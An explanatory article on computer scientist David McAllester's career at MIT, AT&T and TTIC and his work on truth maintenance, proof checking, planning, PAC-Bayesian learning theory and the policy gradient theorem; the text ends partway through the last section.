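# David McAllester: career, research and views on AI

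## Who is David McAllester, and what positions has he held?

David McAllester is an American computer scientist who has worked on automated reasoning, planning, programming languages, machine learning and computer vision. Automated reasoning means getting a computer to derive conclusions from stated facts by rules of logic. Machine learning means getting a computer to work out its own rules from data. He spent the last 23 years of his academic career at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC), a small graduate school of computer science on the University of Chicago campus. He was its chief academic officer for the first 15 of those years.

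He retired in September 2025 and became TTIC's first Professor Emeritus. He is now focusing on a software startup called Platonics, which, according to TTIC's *Faculty Highlight*, will build a competitor to Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Several older web pages are out of date and still present him as a serving professor, including the short biography on his own TTIC page, where he is "currently a Professor". His colleagues held a farewell ceremony on October 3, 2025, and the next month, according to the news archive of TTIC (2026), another professor took over his endowed chair.

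### Education and early posts

McAllester earned a bachelor's degree in 1978, a master's in 1979 and a doctorate in 1987, all from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Gerald Jay Sussman, an MIT computer scientist, supervised the doctorate, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *David Allen McAllester*. McAllester did research throughout the eight years between his master's and doctorate, and by 1987 he had worked on truth maintenance systems (programs that record the reason for each belief so they can withdraw it if its premises no longer hold), the foundations of mathematics, computer chess and a system for checking proofs.

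He taught at Cornell University in the 1987–88 academic year, then returned to MIT and stayed on the faculty until 1995. He spent the next seven years on the technical staff of AT&T Labs-Research, then left for TTIC in 2002.

McAllester has supervised or co-supervised at least three doctoral students, though the Mathematics Genealogy Project lists only Robert Givan, who finished at MIT in 1996. Pedro Savarese completed a doctorate under him at TTIC in 2025, with a thesis on making deep learning more efficient. McAllester also co-supervised Ross Girshick at the University of Chicago. Girshick went on to research posts at Microsoft and at FAIR, Meta's AI laboratory, and became one of the better-known people in computer vision.

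### Logical rules and learning from data

McAllester began his career writing programs that reason by logical rules and later turned to programs that learn from data. A logical program starts from premises that somebody has written down, such as "every square is a rectangle", "every rectangle has four right angles" and "this figure is a square". Using the rule "if every A is a B, and x is an A, then x is a B", it concludes that the figure is a rectangle and then that it has four right angles. If the premises are true, the conclusion must be too, and anyone can check the steps. But the number of possible chains of steps grows explosively with the number of premises, so the program needs a clever way to choose which ones to try. Somebody also has to supply the premises, which is feasible in geometry but not for a task like spotting a bicycle in a photograph, because nobody can write down, in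 terms of pixels, what all bicycles have in common.

A learning program learns to recognize bicycles from examples. Its makers collect thousands of photographs, label the ones with bicycles in them, and choose a formula with many adjustable numbers that turns a photograph into a score. The program then changes those numbers a little at a time until the scores agree with the labels as often as possible. Nobody has to define a bicycle, but every answer is a guess. A program that does well on the training photographs may do badly on new ones, because a formula with enough adjustable numbers can fit the quirks of the examples and nothing else. People have long disagreed about whether statistics of this sort amount to understanding. At an MIT symposium in 2011, the linguist Noam Chomsky derided researchers who use purely statistical methods to imitate behavior without trying to understand it.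 The computer scientist Peter Norvig answered in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* that neither a table of word probabilities nor a concise grammar without probabilities can model all of language.

McAllester's home page, *David McAllester*, gives some support to the view that he turned from logic to learning around the time he moved to AT&T in 1995. It lists his research areas with the years he worked on each, and none that began before 1996 is about learning. The earlier areas include the Ontic proof-verification system (1984–1995), AI planning (1989–1991) and SAT solving, the search for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula (1988–1997). He began working on reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, in 1996. PAC-Bayesian learning theory, the source of the paper he considers his most significant, followed in 1997, then natural language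 processing in 1999 and computer vision in 2007.

But he kept working on logic. His work on SAT solving and constraint programming continued until 1997, and he lists work on compilers and type theory from 1989 to 2004, so for about eight years he was doing both. The only period without a plainly logical topic is 2004 to 2009, and even then he worked on probabilistic programming, which builds random choices into ordinary programs. In 2009 he started "Type Theory and MathZero", which he marks as continuing to the present, and for the next twelve years he worked on it alongside computer vision. Type theory is the branch of logic that Lean is built on, so Platonics looks more like a continuation of sixteen years of work than a retirement project.

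He gave these round years himself, probably in hindsight, and a date or two may be off. But the overlaps of eight and then twelve years are too long to come from rounding.

### Building TTIC

TTIC had three faculty members in 2002, the year McAllester joined. Mitsuru Nagasawa, president of the Toyota Technological Institute in Nagoya, Japan, had proposed a department-sized American school of computer science in 1999. According to TTIC's *Timeline*, the school began operating in 2001 on the bottom floor of a University of Chicago laboratory building and officially opened in 2003.

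McAllester was chief academic officer of TTIC from 2002 to 2017. In his own biography he dates the post from 2002, but according to the TTIC profile he joined as a professor and became chief academic officer "later". The TTIC chronology lists both the hiring and the appointment under 2002, so any gap between them lasted months at most.

McAllester remembers recruiting as his main job in those days. TTIC was new and had no reputation, so it had to "hire faculty that got people to notice us". A committee of six computer scientists from the University of Chicago helped guide the first choices. TTIC hired the mathematician Stephen Smale in the same year as McAllester. John Langford and Adam Kalai arrived in 2003 and raised the institute's profile in machine learning. McAllester also designed the institute's first website and photographed the building.

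In 2004 he helped to launch the Research Assistant Professor programme, from an idea of Stuart Kurtz's. The post was meant to be something other than a postdoctoral fellowship, in which a young researcher usually works on a senior person's project with a senior person's money. A research assistant professor at TTIC is a member of the faculty for a fixed term, with no route to tenure and no compulsory teaching. The institute pays for the position, and its holders can apply for grants in their own name and co-advise students. This was a clever offer for a small school to make, because it could bring in ambitious people without having to promise them a permanent job. (TTIC describes Langford as the first to hold the post, though he came a year before the date it gives for the launch. Either he took the title after he arrived or the job came before the formal programme.)

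Over the same two years, McAllester worked on the doctoral curriculum with the new faculty and with partners at the University of Chicago. A teaching agreement in March 2003 let TTIC's students take the university's courses, and in August 2003 the state of Illinois authorised the institute to grant degrees. Three students enrolled in September 2004, and one of them, Wonseok Chae, received the first doctorate in September 2009. By 2025 the institute had awarded 53 doctorates.

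He also helped set up an outside panel of senior professors from leading universities to advise on academic matters. The TTIC profile calls it the External Academic Committee, but elsewhere the institute calls it the External Advisory Committee. One entry in the TTIC chronology dates the committee to September 2002. According to a fuller entry, the idea came up that month and the trustees approved the committee and its functions in September 2004, so 2004 is the better starting date for a working body.

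Accreditation by the Higher Learning Commission took longer. A doctorate carries little weight elsewhere unless a recognized agency has accredited the school. TTIC sent its letter of intent in 2003, had its first site visit in 2004 and won accreditation on October 1, 2009. McAllester remembers the process as taking about ten years, but it took six from the letter, or seven from his arrival. He attributes the delay to the commission's requirement that TTIC be financially independent of Toyota Motor Corporation, its founding donor. TTIC needed time to get legal control of a large enough endowment.

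TTIC lists a 2005 pledge of $90 million from the Nagoya institute as a permanently restricted gift, which normally means that a school may spend the earnings but must keep the principal. It also lists $102 million in restricted gifts from Toyota Motor ($5 million in 2002, $12 million in 2009 and $85 million in 2015) and an unrestricted $65 million from the company in 2014. Most of Toyota Motor's money came after accreditation, so the commission presumably objected to the company's control over the endowment and not to its donations.

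McAllester handed the job of chief academic officer to Avrim Blum in August 2017. Blum, a specialist in machine learning theory, had been on the faculty at Carnegie Mellon since 1992. He still has the job and has also been interim president since September 2025. In June 2018, TTIC had eleven tenure-track professors, eight research assistant professors and thirty students. It had grown from three people, though it was still very small for an American computer science department.

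He stayed on as a professor for another eight years. When he retired, he said he had most liked the freedom to choose his research at TTIC, helped by a teaching load of one course a year. At his farewell, his colleague Karen Livescu credited him with the habit people at TTIC have of talking to researchers outside their own fields. Farewell speeches tend to be generous, but her remark is consistent with his home page, which lists eighteen research areas.

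### Honours

McAllester has written more than 100 refereed papers, according to TTIC's *Dr. David McAllester*, and three of them have won prizes for lasting influence. The table lists his main honours.

| Year | Honour | Awarding body | Given for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Fellow | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) | Career |
| 2010 | Classic Paper Award | AAAI | 1991 paper on planning, with David Rosenblitt |
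| 2010 | "Lifetime Achievement" prize | PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge | Object detector, with Pedro Felzenszwalb, Ross Girshick and Deva Ramanan |
| 2014 | 20-year Test of Time Award | Association for Logic Programming | 1994 paper on computing with intervals, with Frédéric Benhamou and Pascal Van Hentenryck |
| 2018 | Longuet-Higgins Prize | Technical Committee on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence, at the CVPR vision conference | 2008 paper on object detection, with Felzenszwalb and Ramanan |
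| 2023 | Lenore Blum professorship | TTIC | Endowed chair |

McAllester's three test-of-time awards are for papers on planning, intervals and object detection, and they come from three separate research communities. The TTIC profile describes such prizes as marking a paper's influence a decade after publication, but that is true only of the object detection paper. The other two received their awards after 19 and 20 years. Two of the three papers date from before he took up machine learning.

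PASCAL VOC was a contest for programs that find objects of twenty kinds, such as cars and dogs, in ordinary photographs. The detector's makers gave it away free. Three years after it was first entered, the organizers awarded it a "Lifetime Achievement" prize because many other teams were by then using it as a component of their own entries.

In 2017 McAllester shared a best-paper award at a workshop on language processing with Hai Wang, Takeshi Onishi and Kevin Gimpel. In 2022 he received funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. In August 2023 TTIC held DavidFest, a day of talks for his birthday, alongside a YishayFest for the computer scientist Yishay Mansour.

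The Lenore Blum professorship dates from the same year. The computer scientists Lenore and Manuel Blum funded two chairs at the institute with its first large private donation. McAllester was the first to hold the Lenore Blum chair and kept it for about two years. Nathan Srebro, a machine learning theorist and longtime colleague, succeeded him in November 2025.

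## What did he contribute to automated reasoning and planning?

Most of McAllester's early programs use the idea that a computer should first draw the conclusions that are certain and easy to compute, and only then start guessing. He applied it to keeping track of beliefs, checking proofs and solving equations, and the programs that solve large logic problems now use it too.

### Truth maintenance

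A reasoning program often has to withdraw conclusions because an assumption turns out to be false. A truth maintenance system records the reasons for each conclusion, so the program can withdraw only the ones that depended on that assumption. For example, if a program assumes that a car's battery is fine and then finds that it is flat, it can keep the conclusions that had nothing to do with the battery instead of starting again. Jon Doyle introduced the idea in a master's thesis at MIT in 1978. In May of that year McAllester, who was finishing his bachelor's degree, wrote *A Three Valued Truth Maintenance System*. He pointed out that recorded reasons also help with search, because a program that reaches a contradiction can trace it to the faulty choice and go straight back to that point.

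The three values are true, false and unknown. McAllester's *Reasoning Utility Package User's Manual, Version One*, from 1982, describes a mature version in detail. The program stores statements, each with one of the three labels, and clauses. A clause is a list of statements or their negations, at least one of which has to be true, so "if p then q" becomes "not p or q". In a procedure called Boolean constraint propagation, the program counts the parts of each clause that are not yet false. When the count falls to one, the remaining part has to be true, so the program labels its statement true or false to match and stores the clause as the reason. When the count falls to zero, there is a contradiction.

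For example, suppose the program has the clauses "not p or q" and "not q or r", with p, q and r all unknown, so both counts are two. The user then enters p as a premise, a statement the program accepts without a reason. This makes "not p" false, which leaves only q in the first clause, so q becomes true. "Not q" is then false, which leaves only r in the second clause, so r becomes true. If the user asks why r is true, the program prints that r follows from q and, if asked again, that q follows from p.

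Then the user enters "not r" as another premise. Since q is true and r is false, every part of the second clause is now false. The program traces the reasons back from the failed clause. "Not r" is a premise and q came from p, so the program has to drop either p or "not r". In one version of the package, every premise has a certainty from 1 to 5, and the program drops the least certain. If there is a tie, it asks the user which to drop.

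Suppose the program drops p. It first withdraws everything that depended on p, then checks whether any of it has other support. (In the opposite order, two statements could end up supporting only each other.) Propagation then runs again from "not r" and derives "not q" and then "not p", so the program now has a proof that its original premise was false. It never drops the clauses themselves, so a user who suspects that "if p then q" is wrong has to enter it as a premise.

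Propagation is fast, since its running time grows only in proportion to the total size of the clauses, but it misses some consequences. For example, "p or q" and "not p or q" together imply q, whether p is true or false. Propagation doesn't find this, because it acts only when a clause has one open part left, and each of these has two. The 1982 package has a separate command for such cases, which assumes the opposite and looks for a contradiction. If q is false, the first clause gives p and the second gives "not p", so q must be true. In his 1990 survey *Truth Maintenance*, McAllester defended the gap as a compromise, because no known method finds every consequence and is also fast in every case.

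The main rival at the time was Johan de Kleer's system, which works out in advance every smallest set of assumptions that would support each statement. Answering a question then takes only a lookup, but the number of sets can grow exponentially. McAllester asked why anyone would propose an exponential algorithm as an improvement on a linear one. He answered that de Kleer's system is faster when the sets stay small, and that it finds the fewest faults that would explain why a machine is broken, which his own method does not do directly.

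Today's SAT solvers still use the same propagation step. A solver guesses a value for one statement, propagates, guesses another, and backs up when it meets a contradiction. McAllester did not invent the basic rule, which Marques-Silva, Lynce and Malik (2008) trace to a 1960 paper in *Conflict-Driven Clause Learning SAT Solvers*. They cite a 1988 paper he wrote with Ramin Zabih for the name "Boolean constraint propagation". A University of Washington course in spring 2026 still taught it as "the deduction engine at the heart of every SAT solver". The step is also called unit propagation, and the solver zChaff spent most of its running time on it when solving problems from microprocessor design, according to *Unit Propagation*.

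McAllester came to underestimate a related technique, tracing contradictions to their source, which he had recommended in 1978. A truth maintenance system can turn each contradiction into a new clause, such as "not p or r" in the example above, so that the search never repeats the mistake. In 1990 he thought this was of limited value, because the new clauses could pile up exponentially and he knew of nobody who had shown that jumping back to the source of a contradiction helped a search that was already well organized. From the mid-1990s, solvers began learning a clause from every contradiction. They limit the pile-up by deleting some of the learned clauses. Marques-Silva and colleagues give the effectiveness of these solvers as a main reason why SAT is so widely used.

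### Ontic

McAllester's doctoral thesis, *ONTIC* (1987), describes a program that checks mathematical proofs. Textbook proofs leave out most of their steps, and a checker that makes its user fill them all in is tiresome to use. His example is the proof that the square root of 2 is irrational. If p²/q² were equal to 2, then p² and q² would each have an even number of prime factors, so their quotient would too, but 2 has only one. This proof takes only a few lines, but it relies on at least six unstated facts, including that every natural number has a unique collection of prime factors.

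Ontic automatically searches a library of several hundred definitions and lemmas for the missing facts. Combining all of them would produce too many conclusions, so the user names a few "focus objects", such as a set S and a family of sets F, and Ontic draws conclusions only about those. It uses four inference methods. Two are Boolean constraint propagation and congruence closure, which substitutes equals for equals, so if a = b, then f(a) = f(b). The other two were new. Focused binding applies a general lemma to any focus object of the right type. Generalization concludes that something holds for every member of a set once Ontic has shown it for an arbitrary member, without assuming anything else about that member.

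One session in the thesis shows how the user and Ontic divide the work of a proof. Every set in a family F contains S, and the user wants to prove that S lies inside the intersection of F, the set of things that belong to every set in F. The user first tells Ontic to consider an arbitrary member x of S. Ontic rejects this step because S might be empty, so the user has to suppose that S has a member. Ontic cannot yet establish that x is in the intersection, so the user introduces an arbitrary set S2 from the family. Ontic then deduces the rest without further help: x is in S and S is inside S2, so x is in S2. Since S2 was arbitrary, x is in every set of the family and therefore in the intersection. Since x was also arbitrary, all of S is in the intersection. Ontic then handles the case where S is empty by assuming that the claim is false and finding a contradiction.

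McAllester tested Ontic by working from the axioms of set theory to the Stone representation theorem, which says that every Boolean algebra (a structure obeying the laws of "and", "or" and "not") has the same form as some collection of sets. He compared four of the larger proofs with English versions. The Ontic proofs ranged from about the same length to 2.7 times as long, by word count. One took 73 symbols in Ontic and 75 words in a textbook.

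These are impressive figures for 1987, though they flatter the program a bit. They leave out the lemmas already in the library, and McAllester's reply, that a mature library would seldom need additions, was a prediction. He also took the measurements himself, on four proofs. For the 75-word proof there is a shorter textbook version, and Ontic's is about twice as long as that one. (He objected that the shorter version skips a step with the words "it is not hard to see".)

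He wanted Ontic to be a rough model of how people follow proofs as well as a useful tool. As a model, it had mixed results, because it was better than people at reasoning about equations and worse at mathematical induction.

Ontic's language is set theory with an English-like syntax of noun phrases and verb phrases. McAllester touched on the preference behind this design in 1994, on the mailing list of QED, a project to put all important mathematics into one computer-checked library. He agreed with the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn that mathematics is "just language", plus a brain to handle it, but he distinguished Platonic language from formal language and found the Platonic kind easier to think with. Roughly, Platonic language treats numbers and sets as things that exist, while formal language treats a proof as symbols rearranged by fixed rules.

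Konrad Slind (1994), in *Re: Remarks on David's Mail of Oct. 25*, replied that this might be true of private thought, but that formalism "creeps in as soon as you have to share your thoughts with others", which was the purpose of QED. He wrote that, for a user, Platonism is only the feeling of working with a very good, perhaps impossibly good, program. Their positions were closer than they sound, because Ontic was fully formal, but McAllester had designed it so that a user could talk about "a member of S" and leave most of the rules to the machine.

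### Planning

A planning program takes a starting situation, some goals and a list of possible actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The obvious method, building the plan from the first action to the last, fixes the order of actions before there is any reason to. Partial-order planning fixes the order of two actions only when something requires it.

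Suppose the goals are a painted ladder and a painted ceiling. The planner adds two actions, "paint the ladder" and "paint the ceiling", in no particular order. Painting the ceiling requires a dry ladder, and the ladder is dry at the start. The planner stores this as a causal link from the start to "paint the ceiling", which means that the ladder has to stay dry in between. Painting the ladder would make it wet, so that action is a threat to the link. No action can go before the start, so the planner puts "paint the ladder" after "paint the ceiling", which completes the plan.

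If there were two ladders and the goal were to paint either one, the planner could also choose the one that nobody is standing on. *Resolving Threats to Unsafe Links*, which describes a later planner, lists the standard remedies as moving the threat earlier, moving it later, or making sure it involves a different object.

McAllester and Rosenblitt (1991), in *Systematic Nonlinear Planning*, took this approach from NONLIN, an older planner by Austin Tate, and made it simpler and "systematic". A systematic planner never examines the same plan, or the same unfinished plan, more than once. If the example also included an action "wipe the ladder dry", the sequence "wipe, paint the ceiling" could come up twice, once with the starting situation as the source of the dry ladder and once with the wiping as the source. McAllester and Rosenblitt prevented this by treating an action as a threat even if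 it only supplies the same fact again. Wiping then can't come between the start and the painting unless it is itself the source, so the sequence is compatible with only one set of links.

A planner that never repeats a plan can still be slow, because it may have a vast number of different plans to go through. The additional threats also make it settle the order of actions earlier, which partial-order planning was meant to avoid. In 1994 researchers were still testing whether it was better to protect a link against all threats, some or none, and found that the answer depended on the problem. Others showed that a planner could safely put off dealing with certain threats until the end. The algorithm's simplicity may have mattered more than its systematicity. By 1993 at least five other papers had built on the algorithm.

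Later in the 1990s the field moved to other methods. Avrim Blum, who later succeeded McAllester as chief academic officer at TTIC, developed one of them, Graphplan, with Merrick Furst. Another was to turn planning into logic, an approach that *Planning as Satisfiability* credits to Henry Kautz and Bart Selman. The program picks a number of time steps, say two, and writes a statement for every action and fact at each step, such as "paint the ladder at step 1". It then adds clauses requiring that if an action is taken at one step, its preconditions hold at that step and its effects hold at the next. A SAT solver looks for truth values that satisfy all the clauses. If it finds some, the actions marked true are the plan, and if there are none, the program tries three steps.

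McAllester joined Kautz and Selman for the 1996 paper "Encoding Plans in Propositional Logic", which examines how best to write such clauses. Kautz lists it in *STRIPS Planning as Boolean Satisfiability Testing*. One of its encodings translates causal links into propositional logic. Planners of this kind came to rival and often beat other planners, using solvers not designed for planning. This work connected McAllester's two lines of research, because a solver searching for a plan spends much of its time on Boolean constraint propagation.

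### Intervals and games

Propagation also works on numbers. If x + y = 5 and both lie between 0 and 10, then x cannot be more than 5, because y is at least 0. The same goes for y, so both ranges shrink from [0,10] to [0,5] without any guessing. When the ranges stop shrinking, the solver cuts one in half and tries each part. In his 1990 survey, McAllester singled out a programming language by Pascal Van Hentenryck as a highly successful use of constraint propagation. Four years later, the two of them and Frédéric Benhamou published their prize-winning paper on intervals, which gave a stronger way to shrink the ranges for harder equations. The method tests a thin slice at the end of a range and cuts it off if no solution can lie there.

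McAllester's work on games dealt with how a program should choose which positions to search more deeply. A chess program looks some moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches, and works back to a value for the current position, assuming both sides play their best. Some of the scores will be wrong. In 1988 McAllester proposed counting how many would have to change together to give the current position a particular new value, and called this the conspiracy number. The program should search further if one changed score is enough, whereas a value that would take ten changes is fairly safe. In *Alpha-Beta-Conspiracy Search* (2002), McAllester and Yuret built a related idea into the standard search method for chess. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the makers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, mentioned this later method in a 1999 paper, but that is weak evidence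 that it influenced the machine.

### Back to proof

McAllester returned to the foundations of proof more than a decade after he stopped work on Ontic. The best-known result is MathZero, which he described in a 2020 paper. The name alludes to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that was given only the rules of go and chess and learned them by playing against itself. McAllester asked what it would take for a program to learn mathematics this way, since mathematics has no opponent or final score.

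He proposed a form of dependent type theory as the rules of the game, with ordinary sets as the types. In a dependent type theory, the type of one thing may depend on another. A group, for example, is a set together with an operation on that set. He proposed classification as the objective. Given a concept, the program should find all the things that fall under it, counting two as the same if they differ only in what their elements are called. Two finite sets are the same in this sense when they have equally many elements, so a program that classified finite sets would arrive at the natural numbers. The idea is attractive because it gives a reason to invent numbers. But the paper offers only a proposal and a supporting logical theory, and he did not train a program to play the game. A second paper, in 2021, connected the theory with the account of mathematical structure by Bourbaki, a group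 of mostly French mathematicians.

With Platonics, McAllester returns from theory to software. It is meant to rival Lean, which has a long head start. Lean's users have built a large shared library of checked mathematics, Mathlib, and many of the AI systems that write computer-checkable proofs use Lean. McAllester knows from Ontic how much a library matters, since Ontic could take larger steps as its library grew. A new system will need its own library or a way to use Lean's.

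## What did he contribute to machine learning?

McAllester is best known for PAC-Bayesian theory, which he developed at AT&T in the late 1990s. It provides a way to calculate how far to trust a rule that a program has learned from examples. He also shares credit for a central theorem of reinforcement learning and for an object detector that led its field around 2010.

### The price of a rule

Suppose a spam filter makes mistakes on 5% of the 10,000 emails in its training set. Its true error, meaning its error on new emails, is probably higher. If somebody had written the filter's rule before looking at the training emails, those emails would be a fair test of it, and with 95% probability the true error would be at most 1.2 percentage points above 5%. But a learning program searches through a huge number of rules and keeps one that does well on the training emails, so part of its success may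 be luck, just as one of a thousand people who each toss a coin ten times will quite likely get ten heads.

The older remedy is to add a penalty that grows with the number of rules the program could have chosen. McAllester (1998), in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, priced each rule separately instead. Before seeing any data, the user divides a total weight of 1 among the rules, giving rule h the weight P(h). Then, with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of m training examples, every rule satisfies

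true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)).

The proof is short. Each rule h has a penalty large enough that the probability of the rule looking better than it is by more than the penalty is at most δP(h). The weights P(h) add up to 1, so the probability that any rule does so is at most δ.

One natural choice is to give more weight to rules that take fewer bits to write down. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a 100-bit rule with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ has a penalty of about 0.06, while a 10,000-bit rule weighted the same way has a penalty of about 0.59.

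"PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant's theory of learning. "Bayesian" refers to P, which works like the prior beliefs in Bayesian statistics. The bound holds even if P is badly chosen, though it will be loose, whereas Bayesian conclusions usually depend on the prior being right.

In *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* (2003), McAllester credited Andrew Barron with a 1991 guarantee very similar to his own. Barron's version used the true errors, which are unknown, so a program could not compute it from its own data. John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson had also given a PAC analysis of a Bayesian method in 1997.

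### From single rules to distributions

Most learned rules contain adjustable real numbers. A smooth prior gives each such rule weight zero, so its penalty is infinite. McAllester avoided this problem by bounding the average error of a distribution Q over rules. A program using Q draws a rule at random for each prediction. In 1998 he handled the case where Q is the prior restricted to some set of rules, and *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging* (1999) extended the result to any Q.

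The penalty now depends on the KL divergence KL(Q||P), which is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) when h is drawn from Q. Suppose P gives a million rules equal weight. If a program chooses one of them, the divergence is ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. If a thousand of them fit the data equally well and the program picks among those at random, the divergence is ln(1,000), or about 6.9, so the penalty is smaller.

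In its modern form, the theorem says that with probability at least 1−δ, for every Q at once,

true error ≤ training error + √((KL(Q||P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / (2m)).

McAllester's 1999 version, as Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, gives it, was

true error ≤ training error + √((KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ) + (5/2) ln m + 8) / (2m − 1)).

Robert Schapire suggested a more direct proof, and the 2003 paper replaces (5/2) ln m + 8 with ln m + 2. John Langford and Matthias Seeger found a sharper way to measure the gap between the two errors. Andreas Maurer then reduced the remaining term to ln(2√m) in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, first posted in 2004.

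With 10,000 examples, δ = 0.05, a training error of 0.05 and a KL divergence of 50, the 1999 version of the bound guarantees a true error of at most 0.115, and the modern version guarantees at most 0.104. If the KL divergence is 5,000, both give about 0.55, which is useless for a two-way choice because tossing a coin has an error of 0.5. The later refinements tighten the bound only slightly, and in practice a useful guarantee depends almost entirely on keeping the KL divergence low.

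The modern proof has three steps. Write Δ for the gap between a rule's true error and its training error.

1. **Change of measure.** For any function f of the rules, the average of f under Q is at most KL(Q||P) plus the logarithm of the average of eᶠ under P. Take f = 2mΔ². This replaces Q, which depends on the data, with P, which does not.
2. **A bound on the exponential moment.** For one rule fixed in advance, large gaps are so rare that the expected value of e^(2mΔ²) over all possible samples is at most 2√m (for m of 8 or more). Since P was also fixed in advance, the average under P has the same limit.
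3. **Markov's inequality.** A positive quantity is more than 1/δ times its expected value with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1−δ, the average under P is at most 2√m/δ.

Together, these steps show that the average of 2mΔ² under Q is at most KL(Q||P) + ln(2√m/δ). Dividing by 2m and taking the square root gives the theorem, because the average gap is at most the square root of the average squared gap. The first step works for every Q, so the program can find its Q by any method. According to Maurer, the third step is the loosest.

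McAllester also worked out which Q gives the best guarantee when the number of rules is finite. This Q multiplies each rule's prior weight by e^(−β × training error), for a suitable number β, so a rule's weight falls exponentially as its training error increases.

### Neural networks

For a long time these bounds were too loose to be useful for neural networks. Alquier's example is a small network with 100 hidden units that sorts images of 100 by 100 pixels into two classes. Even if every weight can only be +1 or −1, there are 2^1,000,100 possible networks. With 10,000 training images and no training mistakes, the bound on the error rate is about 5.9. (The tutorial prints 13.58, which seems to be a slip.) An error rate can't exceed 1 anyway, so researchers call such a bound vacuous.

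McAllester returned to the problem in *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (2013), which his TTIC page recommends to newcomers ahead of his original papers. In dropout, a training method for neural networks, the program randomly switches off part of the network at each step. McAllester modelled this as setting each parameter to zero with probability α and adding random noise to the rest. If Θ is the list of parameters, the KL divergence falls from ½‖Θ‖² to ((1−α)/2)‖Θ‖², so dropping half the parameters halves the divergence. However, training error rises because the network works with pieces missing. This was a neat explanation of why dropout might help, but it did not produce a tight bound for a deep network.

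Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, finally got useful bounds for networks with millions of parameters trained on only tens of thousands of examples. They defined Q by adding random noise to the trained parameters, centred P on the random values from which training had started, and adjusted Q to minimize the bound itself. This works because training tends to end in flat regions, where small changes to the parameters hardly affect the error. Q can then be wide, which lowers the KL divergence. On a standard set of handwritten digits, their upper bounds on the error were 0.16 to 0.22, while the actual error was about 0.03. According to Alquier, a later team got a bound of 0.0279 on the same digits by using part of the data to choose the prior and the rest to compute the bound.

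McAllester also worked with Behnam Neyshabur, Srinadh Bhojanapalli and Nathan Srebro on why large networks generalize. In one 2017 paper they compared several proposed explanations, including small parameters and flatness. They argued that flatness means little without considering the parameters' scale, and that PAC-Bayesian theory combines the two. Their second paper, *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (2017), calculates how much a network's output can change when noise disturbs its parameters, which depends on how much each layer can stretch its input. If the noise is too small to overturn the network's confident answers, an error bound for the noisy network also covers the ordinary one. This removes the need for random predictions, but the bounds are still far too large to be useful for realistic networks.

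These results bear on the old question of why a network big enough to memorize random labels can still generalize from real ones. Theories that measure only the size of the space of possible rules can't explain this. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that PAC-Bayesian theory can, because its penalty depends on the rule that training finds. A huge network can generalize well as long as training favours simple solutions, just as a polynomial with hundreds of terms can fit a straight line well if the high powers are penalized.

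### Large language models

Recent work gets bounds for models with billions of parameters by counting only the changes made after the main training. The base model is fixed before the new data arrives, so it can be part of the prior without loosening the bound.

In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) apply this to models that check whether another AI's output is safe. In their most extreme setting, they adapt an 8-billion-parameter judge using one 2-bit number in each of its 32 layers, or 64 bits in all. The usual method also stores a 16-bit scaling factor for every layer, for a total of 576 bits. They use a single scaling factor for the whole model, which reduces the total to 80 bits. In the modern formula above, with 10,000 examples and a few extra bits to encode the length, this cuts the penalty from about 0.14 to about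 0.06, though they use a tighter formula. Across five models and four datasets, the shared factor always gave the best guarantee.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, did something similar for models that learn from automatically checked answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and programming. They first train a model without restrictions, then teach a second copy to imitate it while changing very few parameters. The copy keeps 84–97% of the first model's performance, and its guaranteed accuracy is within 6–11% of its actual accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy is also higher than the base model's accuracy, which shows that the training improved performance on new problems. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) leaves the parameters unchanged and gives a guarantee for the choice of prompt instead.

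The main criticism is that most of the guarantees apply to randomized, rounded or compressed networks and may not hold for the originals, as *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out. A 2024 bound for Llama 2, for example, covers a version with its parameters rounded to 2 bits. One reply is to deploy the model that has the guarantee, as Lamb and colleagues propose for their judges. This works well when compression reduces accuracy only slightly, but it doesn't help anyone who wants a guarantee for the original.

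Another, simpler objection is that one could just test the model on data kept out of training. Holding out 1,000 of the 10,000 examples gives a penalty of about 0.04 without any theory of compression. Lamb and colleagues reply that labelled safety data is scarce, and that a test score does not explain why a model generalizes. They find that the complexity of the adaptation matters more to the guarantee than the size of the base model, partly because the formula penalizes only the adaptation's complexity. A held-out test is hard to beat for certifying a single model, and the stronger argument for PAC-Bayesian theory is that it helps explain generalization. Both methods also assume that future cases resemble the sample, so a judge's guarantee no longer holds if users start sending it different kinds of prompts.

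### The policy gradient theorem

McAllester worked on reinforcement learning for only about three years. In 1999, at the end of that period, he published the policy gradient theorem with Richard Sutton, Satinder Singh and Yishay Mansour.

A policy gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in situation s, and it depends on adjustable numbers θ. The program wants to change θ in the direction that most increases J, the total reward it can expect. The difficulty is that a change in θ affects which situations come up later as well as which actions the program takes, and the program usually has no formula for how the world responds. The theorem says that

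∇J(θ) = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) q(s,a),

where ∇ means the rate of change with respect to θ, d(s) is how often the policy visits situation s, and q(s,a) is the reward to expect after taking action a there. There is no term for the change in d(s). The program can therefore estimate the right direction just by acting and recording what happens.

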